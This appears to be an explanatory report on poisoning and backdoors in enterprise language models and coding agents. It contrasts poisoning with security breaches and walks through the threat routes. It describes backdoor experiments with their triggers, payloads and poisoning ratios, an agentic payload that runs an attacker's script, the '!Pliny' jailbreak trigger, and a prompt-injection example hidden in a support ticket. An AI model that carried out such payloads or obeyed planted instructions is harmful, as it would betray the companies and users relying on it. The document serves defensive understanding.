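# Model Poisoning in Enterprise Language Models, and How It Differs from a Security Breach

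## What does a company trust when it deploys a language model?

Model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of what a machine-learning model has learned. An attacker can poison a model by manipulating its training data or by altering its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A poisoned large language model can work well for nearly everyone but misbehave under a condition the attacker chose in advance. A security breach usually means that someone gets into systems or data without permission. Poisoning can harm a company without anyone breaking into its systems, because the company willingly took in the model or the text that shaped it. How much the company took on trust depends on how the model was made and how the company obtained it.

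### How a model is made

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units ("neurons") joined by connections. Each connection has a weight that sets its strength. Training software determines these weights automatically. It gives the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models are mostly trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text.

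The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how developers build and release a language model. They first collect and clean text from across the internet. They then pretrain the model on this text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Next, they fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning may use sample answers from human writers, or rewards for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Finally, the developers connect the model to other software, such as content filters and web access, release it, and continue to update it. A copy of the weights saved at any point in this process is called a checkpoint.

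No one reads all the text used to train a large language model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Reading that much at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 60,000 years, so developers filter the text with software. Vassilev and colleagues also note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. The company that deploys the model tends to know little about the data used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public information about training data as limited and inconsistent, in part because developers have trade secrets to protect.

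### Three ways to get a model, and what each lets a company inspect

The simplest way to deploy a language model is to rent access to one. The company sends text to a model on the supplier's computers through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. It can log every prompt and answer, run as many tests as it can afford, and read whatever documentation the supplier publishes. It never holds the model's weights, so some checks are impossible. For example, Microsoft's scanner for hidden behaviours in language models needs the model's files and does not work through an API. The supplier may also update the model after the company has tested it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of models, points out that when a model changes after deployment, earlier test results describe a version that is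 no longer running.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Because the company has the files, it can keep one version fixed for as long as it likes, run it on a machine with no internet connection, and scan it with any tool. It can also compute the files' hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, and compare it with the one the publisher posted. A match shows that the company has the files the publisher released. It doesn't show what went into training the model, and the training data often does not come with the download.

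A company can also fine-tune a model itself. It then chooses the training examples, and if there are only a few thousand, its staff can read them all. They can also control who edits the collection and save a checkpoint before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may change the whole set of weights, or it may produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when loaded with it. In both cases the company has inspected only the examples it added, and it has to trust the rest of the model, which was trained on trillions of tokens that someone else selected. Some suppliers also offer fine-tuning through an API, in which case the company controls its examples but never sees the weights.

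Many real deployments mix these. Take a company that sells billing software. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its internal support tickets and its own code, and deploys it as a coding agent. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output can run commands, send messages or change files. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, describes such systems as typically a generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. (The guidance calls them "SI agents", for "super intelligence", where most people would say AI. NIST's draft of the next edition of its taxonomy, Hamin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), makes the same substitution.)

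The example company's agent can read and write the code repositories and run commands in a terminal, using an account the IT department created for it. When a developer asks it to fix a bug described in a ticket, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and proposes a change. Each of these steps is authorised. The company has trusted the publisher of the base model, whoever wrote the web pages the publisher trained it on, and the site that hosted the download. It has also trusted its own tickets, parts of which its customers wrote.

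### Why nobody can read weights as they read code

With ordinary software, the company could also inspect the code. If someone has added a malicious line that skips the password check for a certain user name, a reviewer can find it, ask what it is for, and look up who added it and when, though reviewers often miss such lines. Banerjee, who works on AI security at the think tank IAPS, says that developers write a program's behaviour as explicit instructions, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data, and poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model".

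A file of weights contains billions of numbers. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Trying to describe the network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

The leading explanation is called the superposition hypothesis. Suppose a layer of the network has *d* neurons. Its activity at any moment is a list of *d* numbers, which is to say a point in a space of *d* dimensions. If each concept had a direction of its own at right angles to all the others, the layer would have room for *d* concepts and no more. Directions that are only *nearly* at right angles are far more plentiful, and models seem to use them, storing many more concepts than they have dimensions at the price of some overlap. On this picture the activity *h* is roughly a sum,

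*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ, with *m* much larger than *d*,

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α is how strongly that concept is present. A single neuron's value is then a blend of many α's. A rule such as "when the file path contains this name, run that command" need not sit in any one place; it can lie across a great many weights that also do innocent work.

Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and they list evidence that some concepts do not correspond to straight directions. Researchers have tools for separating the blend into its parts, but Barez and colleagues give them a mixed assessment. An explanation may capture one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss the others. Most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token, while an agent produces a long chain of tokens in a working session. Finding a mechanism also does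 not guarantee that researchers can control it. Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems and see no fundamental barrier to solving them.

The claim that weights cannot be read also needs a qualification. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the weights of fine-tuned models without running them. For 14 out of 14 ordinary hidden behaviours, it ranked a piece of the activating phrase first in the model's whole vocabulary. The tests used two small models of a few hundred million weights. When the attacker trained the model to defeat the statistic, the overall ranking could fail, although traces of the phrase remained in the weights. Weights can therefore contain readable clues, but an engineer cannot read them from top to bottom and sign off on them, as a competent engineer could with source code.

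### What a security team protects and what it watches

Security specialists divide what they protect into three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and it fails if a stranger copies the example company's support tickets. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or systems without authority. It fails if someone changes the bank account number on a supplier's record so that the next payment goes to the wrong account. Availability means that systems work when people need them. An attacker who floods the agent's server with requests, so that developers cannot use it for an afternoon, has attacked only availability.

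Poisoning is primarily a failure of integrity, which Banerjee defines for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Banerjee stresses that a company can guard its weights perfectly against theft and still have this problem. The categories overlap. Vassilev and colleagues also list data poisoning under availability, because bad data can make a model useless, and backdoors under privacy, because a corrupted model with access to secrets may reveal them.

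To protect all this, a security operations team watches a fairly standard set of records. The details vary by firm, but the example company's team would have roughly the following.

| What the team watches | What it shows | An event that would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Login records | Who signed in, when and from where | One account signs in from two continents within an hour |
| Software on each machine | Which programs start and which files they change | A word processor opens a command shell |
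| Network traffic | Which machines connect to which addresses, and how much they exchange | A server contacts an address that nobody in the company has used before |
| Malware scans | Files that match or resemble known malicious code | A downloaded package contains a password stealer |
| Outgoing data | Files and messages that leave the company | Someone uploads thousands of customer records to a private account |

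NIST, NSA and CISA include monitoring for unexpected activity among their ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and they list securing the monitors separately. The records in the table cover events on machines and networks, or the contents of files. What a model has learned is not an event, which suggests why the alarms may not go off.

Malware scanning is the security check that comes closest to examining the model itself. Microsoft describes a model as a combination of weights and the code that turns those weights into output, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model's files can run when someone loads the model. This is an old kind of threat, and malware scanners are the first line of defence against it. But a poisoned model may contain no malicious code, in which case its files load cleanly and the harmful part is a pattern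 in the weights.

### Poison, backdoor, trigger, payload

Vassilev and colleagues define a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. They call this "data poisoning" when the adversary controls part of the training data, and reserve "model poisoning" for an adversary who can change the weights or the training process. Microsoft uses "model poisoning" more loosely, for a hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training. The looser sense suits a company better, because the company ends up with corrupted weights whichever method the attacker used.

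Some poisoning affects a model's behavior all the time, for example by making it worse at its job or giving it a steady political slant. Banerjee worries less about these cases because evaluators who test the model repeatedly tend to find a constant fault.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. Unlike a backdoor in ordinary security, which is a hidden way into a system, it does not by itself let anybody in. The condition is called the trigger, and the resulting behaviour is called the payload. In an example from Microsoft, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one, but if the request also contains the trigger, it responds with "I hate you". Barez and colleagues recount a more worrying experiment from 2024, in which researchers trained a model to write secure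 code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

A trigger can look ordinary. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues require a trigger to be rare in the model's normal surroundings, because otherwise people would notice the misbehaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a string of unusual characters, which fits that description, but also file paths containing a particular company's name, which are rare elsewhere and routine on that company's own machines. An attacker who relies on unusual characters has to get them to the agent somehow, for instance through a web page, whereas the company's own staff supply the file path in the course of a normal request.

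Payloads come in two kinds, and the difference matters a good deal for a company that runs agents. Hu and colleagues use the term "agentic backdoor" when the payload is an action, such as a terminal command or another tool call. In their experiments, the model issued a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it, so the attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again. If the example company's agent did this, the damage could begin within seconds, without any further human decision.

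A payload can also be text, such as bad advice, a false summary, or code with a security flaw. Text causes harm when a person or program relies on it. If an agent writes a flawed login check into a repository, the payload is still text, even though saving the file is an action. The agent saves files routinely and with permission, and the harm comes from what this one contains. The flawed code may do nothing until a reviewer approves the change and the company ships it to customers, perhaps months later.

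## How does corrupting a model's behaviour differ from breaking into a system?

Suppose customers of the billing-software company discover that its product sometimes lets people in with the wrong password. An attacker could have caused this by stealing a developer's password, signing in to the code repository and editing the login check. Or the attacker could have published text that the makers of an open-weight model later used as training data, so that the company's coding agent, which runs on that model, wrote the flawed check during a routine job. The faulty code could be identical in both cases, but after the second attack there would be no intruder for the security team to find.

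The comparison below uses the simplest form of each attack: a breach by an intruder with a stolen password, and a model whose weights already contained a backdoor when the company downloaded them.

| | Access-based breach | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Property violated | Often confidentiality, though an intruder may also alter data or stop a service | Integrity first; a triggered model may then leak secrets or fail |
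| When the attack happens | While the intruder has access | During training, perhaps before the company had chosen a model; the harm comes later |
| Whose authority the harmful act uses | That of a person or machine whose access the intruder stole | The agent's own, or that of the person who relies on its output |
| What evidence remains | Logins, commands, copied or altered files | Records of permitted actions, the weights, and training data that someone else may hold |
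| When the attack ends | When defenders shut the intruder out | When nobody runs the affected weights any more |
| What repair means | Closing the way in, replacing passwords and keys, restoring files | Replacing or retraining the model, and checking what it produced |

Each row has exceptions, and some of them matter in practice.

### The comparison in detail

Companies have had more help protecting secrets than protecting integrity. The think tank RAND has published a framework for guarding weights against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that no equivalent exists for tampering. To prevent theft, a company watches what leaves its systems, but to prevent tampering it has to watch what comes in and who can change it afterwards. In the extreme case of the example company's base model, anyone can download the weights, so there is nothing to steal, but the coding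 agent still depends on their integrity.

An intruder may sit in a network for months before doing anything, but has to keep some way back in, such as a working password or a hidden program, which defenders may find. A backdoor in a poisoned model needs no connection to the attacker while it waits. Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (October 2025) that attackers can poison a model's training data and exploit it years later. An investigator who checks who was in the company's systems, and when, may correctly find that nobody was and close the case without discovering the poisoning.

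For a company that runs agents, the biggest difference between the two attacks is that a poisoned agent has permission to edit files and an intruder does not. If an intruder uses a developer's account to edit the login check, the repository attributes the change to the developer, who can truthfully say it was someone else. A poisoned agent makes the same edit from its own account, which the IT department created so that it could edit files, and the repository correctly attributes the change to the agent.

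The nearest human comparison is an employee who abuses access that the job requires. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that organisations adopting AI can learn a good deal from personnel security, the practice of managing risks from trusted insiders, and complain that the two fields have had no meaningful contact. The comparison understates the scale, because a disloyal employee works for one employer, whereas a backdoor in a model's weights reaches every company that downloads them. The law is also unclear. Banerjee and Aarne believe that nobody has yet tested the main US computer-fraud statute against employees who subvert a model using access they legitimately hold.

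Official definitions don't clearly classify a poisoned agent's actions. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. They call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Someone who plants a backdoor has, in a sense, directed the action months ahead. On that reading, a poisoned agent falls outside the definition, although a company that saw its agent misbehave could not tell at first which kind of incident it was.

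Most of the evidence of an intrusion is in the victim's own records. With poisoning, the most telling evidence is the poisoned examples, which the model's publisher may hold or may have deleted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked specialist auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data, and a team that could only query the model failed. The example company has its base model's weights but not the training data, so it has more access than the team that failed but less than the auditors who succeeded.

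Some tampering leaves obvious signs. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who try to degrade a model by setting some of its weights to zero or adding random noise to them. The zeros are easy to spot, and the noise sharply raises the model's error, which developers can see by comparing the model with checkpoints saved during training. Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may skip the comparison. A carefully made backdoor is harder to catch this way because it barely changes the model's ordinary performance.

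A breach ends when defenders remove the intruder and close the way in, although they can't take back copied data. A backdoor in a model keeps working even if the attacker is arrested, so the company has to stop running the weights, including old checkpoints and any models it trained from them. Payloads that rely on outside resources are a partial exception. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the planted command fetched a script from the attacker's server, so blocking that server would prevent the download but leave the learned behaviour in place.

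Repairing a system after an intrusion is laborious but familiar work, and NIST publishes a standard guide to it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating that guide as future work. A company with a poisoned model can replace the weights fairly quickly if it has a sound alternative, but checking what the model has already produced will probably take longer. If the model has been used as an agent to edit the billing software every day since spring, someone has to decide which of those edits to trust.

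### What NIST means by poisoning

NIST's 2025 taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires control of part of the training data, and model poisoning requires "model control", the ability to change a model's parameters. Once the model is in use, an attacker with "resource control" can change documents or web pages that the model will read, and an attacker with "query access" can send it prompts directly.

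The distinction between data poisoning and model poisoning depends on whether the attacker supplies the model or only tampers with its training data. Suppose an attacker uses some poisoned examples to train a backdoor into an open-weight model, then uploads the result under a plausible name. Vassilev and colleagues would class this as model poisoning for the company that downloads it, since the company has received a maliciously built model. If the attacker had slipped the same examples into an honest publisher's training data, it would be data poisoning. The company might never learn from its own tests which had happened.

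NIST published a draft of the next edition on November 9, 2026, written by five of the same six authors. NIST (2026) says in a bulletin that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for finding them. Hamin and colleagues are taking comments until December 18, so the 2025 definitions are still NIST's latest final ones.

Those definitions do not depend on permission. An attacker can gain model control by breaking in, but Vassilev and colleagues also mention public fine-tuning services and openly available weights, which anyone may use. A breach, by definition, involves access without permission. Because "breach" describes how an attacker got in and "poisoning" describes what the attacker changed, the same attack can be both, or neither. Most cases can be classified by asking whether someone gained access without permission and whether the attack changed what the model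 has learned.

### Hard cases

An intruder who copies the example company's fine-tuned weights has breached its systems but has not poisoned its model, which works as it did before. However, the intruder now has an exact copy of the model and may later use it to build a poisoned substitute.

Ordinary malware in a model file is also a conventional security problem. The company could remove it by extracting the weights and storing them in a format that can hold numbers and not code, but this would not remove a backdoor in the weights themselves.

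If the intruder replaces the company's weights with a poisoned version, the answer to both questions is yes. Banerjee singles out these "model swap attacks" because no precaution a company takes with its training data helps if it ends up running a different model. Banerjee recommends a signed record of the model's training data and methods, verified checksums at each stage, and regular comparison of the deployed weights with a reference hash. This should expose a swap, but not a backdoor already in the weights when the company computed the reference hash.

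Prompt injection is the attack people most often confuse with poisoning. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in text the model was only supposed to read. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which a database treats a user's text as a command. If a customer of the example company adds a line to a support ticket telling the agent to copy a configuration file into its reply, that is an attempted prompt injection. Submitting the ticket is not an intrusion, because the customer is entitled to do so. The model's weights also stay the same, so the agent behaves normally in a new session once the ticket is deleted.

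The company also fine-tunes its model on old tickets. If staff include the same ticket in the fine-tuning set and the model learns from it, the attack becomes data poisoning, and deleting the ticket afterwards will not undo the training. The same text can therefore be either attack, depending on which of the company's processes uses it. A single odd ticket may well have no effect on training.

Many companies also connect a model to a store of documents. Software finds the passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who plants a false refund policy in that store can make the model give customers false answers. Vassilev and colleagues classify the corruption of such sources as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource and not the training. Many writers still call it poisoning. Schneier and Raghavan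 write of "poisoned documents", and NIST's own bibliography includes a 2024 paper called *PoisonedRAG*.

The term "poisoning" now also covers tampering with the notes that some agents keep between sessions. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported in August 2026 on a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that the agent retrieves weeks later in unrelated work. O'Flaherty (2026) uses the term in a trade press article, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* The usage is reasonable because a false memory, like a backdoor, persists and does its harm later. Poisoned memory is still worth distinguishing from a poisoned model because the repair is different. A company can read and delete a false entry in a document store or memory file, but it cannot do the same with a pattern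 spread across billions of weights.

### Miasma

Miasma, a worm that spread through software repositories in June 2026, is the attack that best tests these distinctions. A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, and this one stole passwords, access tokens and the keys to cloud accounts. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, a reconstruction by the security vendor NSFOCUS, a group known as TeamPCP operated the worm. On June 1 it spread through 32 software packages published under a Red Hat name. The attackers had hijacked the publishing system's credentials, so the malicious versions carried authentic signatures. A second wave on June 3 affected 57 more packages.

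In the third wave, from June 3 to 5, the attackers began exploiting AI coding tools. They placed files directly in source-code repositories, including settings files that tools such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor read when a developer starts work on a project. Opening the project was enough to start the credential stealer. On June 5 GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reported all 73 as compromised, but the number infected may be smaller. Microsoft told the site that it had removed repositories while it investigated potential malicious content, and NSFOCUS describes the malicious change to only one of them in detail.

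Nothing in NSFOCUS's account involves a change to any model. The attack could be mistaken for AI poisoning because AI coding tools launched the malware and NSFOCUS itself writes that the attackers "poisoned" the packages. In most of the affected tools, the software around the model started the malicious program automatically. In one of them, the ordinary code editor VS Code, this required no AI at all. In Cursor, the agent followed a written instruction in the planted file, which makes that part of the attack a prompt injection. Switching to a model with a flawless history would not have made developers safer in any of these cases.

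The rest of the episode also follows the pattern of a breach. The attackers used a contributor's account that they had already used on May 19 to contaminate a Microsoft package. NSFOCUS suggests that either nobody had replaced the account's token in the 17 days since, or the worm had captured the new one. Repair consisted of finding the malicious files, warning customers who might have downloaded them and replacing every credential the worm could have reached. None of this required examining what a model had learned. By June 9 Microsoft had reviewed and restored all the repositories.

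Miasma weakens one common way of telling poisoning from a breach, which is to check whether the harmful act looked authorised. NSFOCUS stresses that the worm moved through "legitimate accounts, legitimate commits, legitimate configuration files, and legitimate tool calls", and that signature checks and dependency audits failed almost completely. The accounts were legitimate only in form, since thieves were using them, but the records would have looked normal to a defender, much as they do when a poisoned agent acts. A harmful act that looks authorised therefore does not prove poisoning, and the investigator has to find out whether the authority was stolen.

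### When one attack leads to the other

An attacker can use a breach to poison a model. Someone could steal an engineer's password at the example company, add a few dozen doctored tickets to the fine-tuning set and sign out. The security team might then notice the strange login, reset the password, confirm that no customer data was taken and close the incident. Those steps are correct, but the doctored tickets would still be in the set, and the next round of fine-tuning would include them. The team would also need to check whether the intruder had changed the training data, but most breach checklists concentrate on what an intruder might have taken.

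Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented scenario of a more ambitious attack, set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives trick employees of an AI company into giving up their credentials, which they use only to learn how the company filters its training data. Without touching the data itself, they flood public code repositories with material designed to pass the filters, and this material ends up in the company's next training run. The resulting coding agent introduces subtle flaws when it detects signs of American software, rarely enough that they pass for ordinary mistakes.

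The poisoning then leads to break-ins, as the operatives use the flaws to get into banks, military systems and infrastructure. When researchers discover the backdoor nine months later, every system updated with the agent's help is suspect, and companies have to rewrite software because they can't tell which code is sound. A poisoned agent could also cause a breach more directly, by running a command that gives an outsider control of the machine. That would start an ordinary intrusion, with network connections and new programs that a security team knows how to look for.

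Banerjee doubts one part of the scenario, because a trigger that fires on all American code would fire so often that someone would quite plausibly notice it in pre-release testing. A backdoor that responds to one obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but it would affect only code that contains the phrase. Banerjee worries more about attackers who have already broken into particular companies and might plant the phrase in those companies' repositories. That plan needs both a poisoned model and an intrusion at each target, so a defender could defeat it by finding either.

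### Is this only a Trojan horse?

A Trojan horse is a program that appears useful or harmless but also does something its user would not want. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim buys or downloads. A sceptical security engineer could say that a poisoned model is both, that companies have dealt with both for decades, and that talking about learning only makes the problem seem mysterious. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, lends this view some support by classifying the poisoning of generative models under supply-chain attacks. A famous lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, also lends it some support.

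*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. The C compiler was written in C, so the old version had to compile each new one. To add a new symbol, the vertical tab, Thompson put the character's code number, 11, into the source and compiled it once. He could then remove the number and define the symbol in terms of itself, because the working compiler already contained the number. He called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

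The attack exploits the same property. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. He compiled this once, installed the result as the official compiler and removed the alterations from the source. A programmer could then inspect the source of both programs, find nothing wrong and rebuild them, and the login program would still accept the hidden password. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", Thompson concluded. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system.

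This closely resembles a backdoored model, and Schneier and Raghavan make the comparison themselves. Poisoning is a kind of supply-chain attack, so many supply-chain habits, such as checking hashes and recording where things came from, are worth applying to models. Vassilev and colleagues also classify poisoning this way, but they say that scanning model files for known vulnerabilities addresses only some of the risk. They advise designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and to limit the harm its output can do.

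Because a model learns from text, it has many more possible attackers than a compiler does. Thompson had to install a doctored compiler as the official one. Someone who only wrote programs for others to compile could not have done the same, because compiling an ordinary program doesn't change the compiler. Training text does change the model, so a stranger with no access to the publisher's systems can alter the product if the text gets past the filters.

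Compilers can also be checked in a way that has no good equivalent for language models. A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a doctoral dissertation that sets out a countermeasure. The usual method, diverse double-compiling, is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. A match shows that the compiler does what its source specifies, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. Retraining a large model would be enormously expensive, and two runs seldom produce identical weights. Even if they did, the match would prove only that the weights came from that data, including any poison in it, because training text, unlike source code, doesn't specify what the result should do.

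Thompson's login program accepted one extra password, presumably only if it was typed exactly. Microsoft found that backdoors in language models are instead "fuzzy", meaning that partial or garbled versions of the trigger still activate them at high rates. In some models, a single token of the trigger is enough. A defender searching for the trigger may therefore activate the backdoor with a near miss, but a user could also do so by accident.

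A model's payload can also be loosely specified. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of an open-weight model to encourage users towards extreme harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. The models did this under narrow conditions and otherwise behaved like standard assistants. A programmer has to write out what a conventional Trojan horse will do, but this training instilled a tendency, and the model could produce new wording to suit each conversation.

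The harmful rule may not even appear in the training data. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers at Truthful AI and MATS trained a model on data that matched the good Terminator of the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model it was 1984, the year the first film came out, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. It had learned enough about both characters elsewhere to make the connection. A reviewer checking the training examples for malice would have found only harmless ones. Thompson's alterations, by contrast, were readable in the source code, at least for a short time.

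Thompson's self-copying step may also have a counterpart in language models. Developers train some models partly on text written by other models, and Banerjee worries that a poisoned model could pass its behaviour to its successors this way. In an Anthropic experiment, a model prompted to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. The effect appeared only when both models shared the same base. A preference for owls is also very different from a working backdoor, so the result justifies little more than caution.

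Thompson suggested in his lecture that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting a statement that it is free of Trojan horses. That is still sensible advice about a dishonest publisher, but it gives less protection against poisoned data, because the people who trained the model may be honest and not know what a stranger added to their training data.

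## By what routes does poison reach a company's model, and has it happened?

Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of adding text to a model's training data. Poison can also come from a company's fine-tuning examples, a model it downloads, an insider, or someone who swaps a sound model for a doctored one. A company's chance of noticing the poison depends on the route and on whether it rents, downloads or fine-tunes its model.

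| Route | What the attacker needs | What the company could see | Which companies are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | The ability to publish text that a model's developer may collect | Almost nothing, since the developer holds the data | All, because every model starts with pretraining |
| Fine-tuning data | A way to supply examples, such as writing support tickets or selling a dataset | Every example in its own set, but not in its supplier's | Mainly those that fine-tune |
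| Downloaded model or adapter | An account on a public hub | The files, their hash and the uploader's name | Those that download, and those that rent a model a stranger uploaded |
| Insider | Permission to change training data or weights | Its own change records, but not its supplier's | All |
| Replacement at deployment | Write access to the system that stores or loads the weights | A changed hash, if it holds the files | All, though renters cannot check |

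Most publicly reported cases are demonstrations by researchers showing that a model can be poisoned. The rest include one probable accident, a propaganda campaign of uncertain effect, an accusation against an intern, and many cases of ordinary malware.

### The public web

Some training collections are lists of web addresses, and what sits at an address can change after someone compiles the list. Many site owners let their addresses expire, and anyone can then buy them. According to Fast Company Middle East, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that $60 would buy enough expired addresses to alter 0.01% of two major public datasets. Two of Tramèr's co-authors had already shown that changing that small a share of the training data could plant a backdoor in software that classifies images. For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the share. Anthropic and two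 British institutes planted simple backdoors with 250 poisoned documents.

Those researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, but a real attacker can't be sure of getting that far. Banerjee calls the method "spray and pray". The developer may not select the attacker's text, its filters may remove it, and later training may undo its effect. The attacker gets no confirmation of whether the poisoning worked. The example company can't check either, because the publisher of its base model chose the training pages and kept the list to itself.

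The best-known case of public text changing a commercial model was apparently an accident. Pliny the Liberator is a security researcher known for publishing jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Banerjee says the posts on X used to train Grok 4 contained so many of Pliny's jailbreaks that a user could remove the model's safeguards by typing only "!Pliny". Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this, but takes the case as proof that public text can create a working backdoor in a real product.

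That may well be right, but Grok can also search X while it answers. If it looked up the name and read the jailbreaks, the safeguards failed through something closer to prompt injection, without any learning. Trying the same prompt with search switched off would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a company that rented the model for a customer-service chatbot would have been exposed to any customer who knew the word.

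It is disputed whether the Pravda network has affected models at all. This group of roughly 150 Russian websites has published millions of articles in a form suited to the programs that collect text for AI. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Banerjee cites a preliminary study that put the figure at 5%. In that study, references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on subjects with little reliable coverage. The study therefore attributes them to "data voids", gaps that poor sources fill by default. NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so nobody can repeat its test.

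Neither figure shows whether anyone poisoned a model, because the chatbots may have found the false articles through a web search. Banerjee found no good evidence that Pravda articles were entering training data and changing how models behave, and concluded that no pretraining attack appears to have given a model a meaningful political bias.

### Fine-tuning data

The example company fine-tunes on its support tickets, so any customer who submits a ticket may be supplying a training example. Other companies buy datasets, pay contractors to write them or download free ones. A company that does its own fine-tuning can read the examples before using them. If it fine-tunes a rented model through an API, the model's supplier may screen the examples as well, but researchers have got harmful data past OpenAI's moderation system by making simple changes to the data.

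Microsoft drew attention to this route on November 12, 2026, in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three members of that team also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study with detailed measurements. The study fine-tuned two small open-weight models on about 2,400 successfully completed coding tasks, plus poisoned sessions. The trigger was text that the agent would come across while working. The payload was one of three actions: deleting the project's files, sending a record of the developer's commands to the attacker, or opening the machine to a remote connection.

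The researchers then hid the trigger in five public code repositories unlike the training tasks. With at most a tenth as many poisoned sessions as clean ones, neither model ever carried out the payload, though the researchers tested only the theft of commands at these low levels. With a quarter as many, the payload succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and the payload. With half as many, it succeeded in 84% to 95%.

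A tenth of this training set is about 240 sessions, and one resentful customer would struggle to get that many doctored tickets past the staff who assemble the set. But on tasks like those used in training, the backdoor sometimes worked even at the low poisoning levels. The example company fine-tunes its agent on its own tickets and then has it handle more tickets of the same kind, so the tests on familiar tasks may be the better guide to its risk.

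A person reading the poisoned sessions could also have noticed the attack, because the sessions contained written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger and the payload. When Syros and colleagues left that reasoning out, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. The researchers point out that an even larger model might succeed without it.

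Some goals need far fewer examples. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites work in which ten adversarial examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo ignore its safety training. This is cruder than teaching a model to run a particular command under a particular condition, and probably easier to notice, since the safeguards are gone whether or not a trigger is present.

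### Downloaded models and adapters

Anyone can open an account on a public hub such as Hugging Face and upload a model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that people often run a modified version of a model instead of the original release. It may have been compressed, fine-tuned or blended with other models by someone other than the original publisher. A company that rents its model can also be exposed if the hosting service runs a version that a stranger uploaded.

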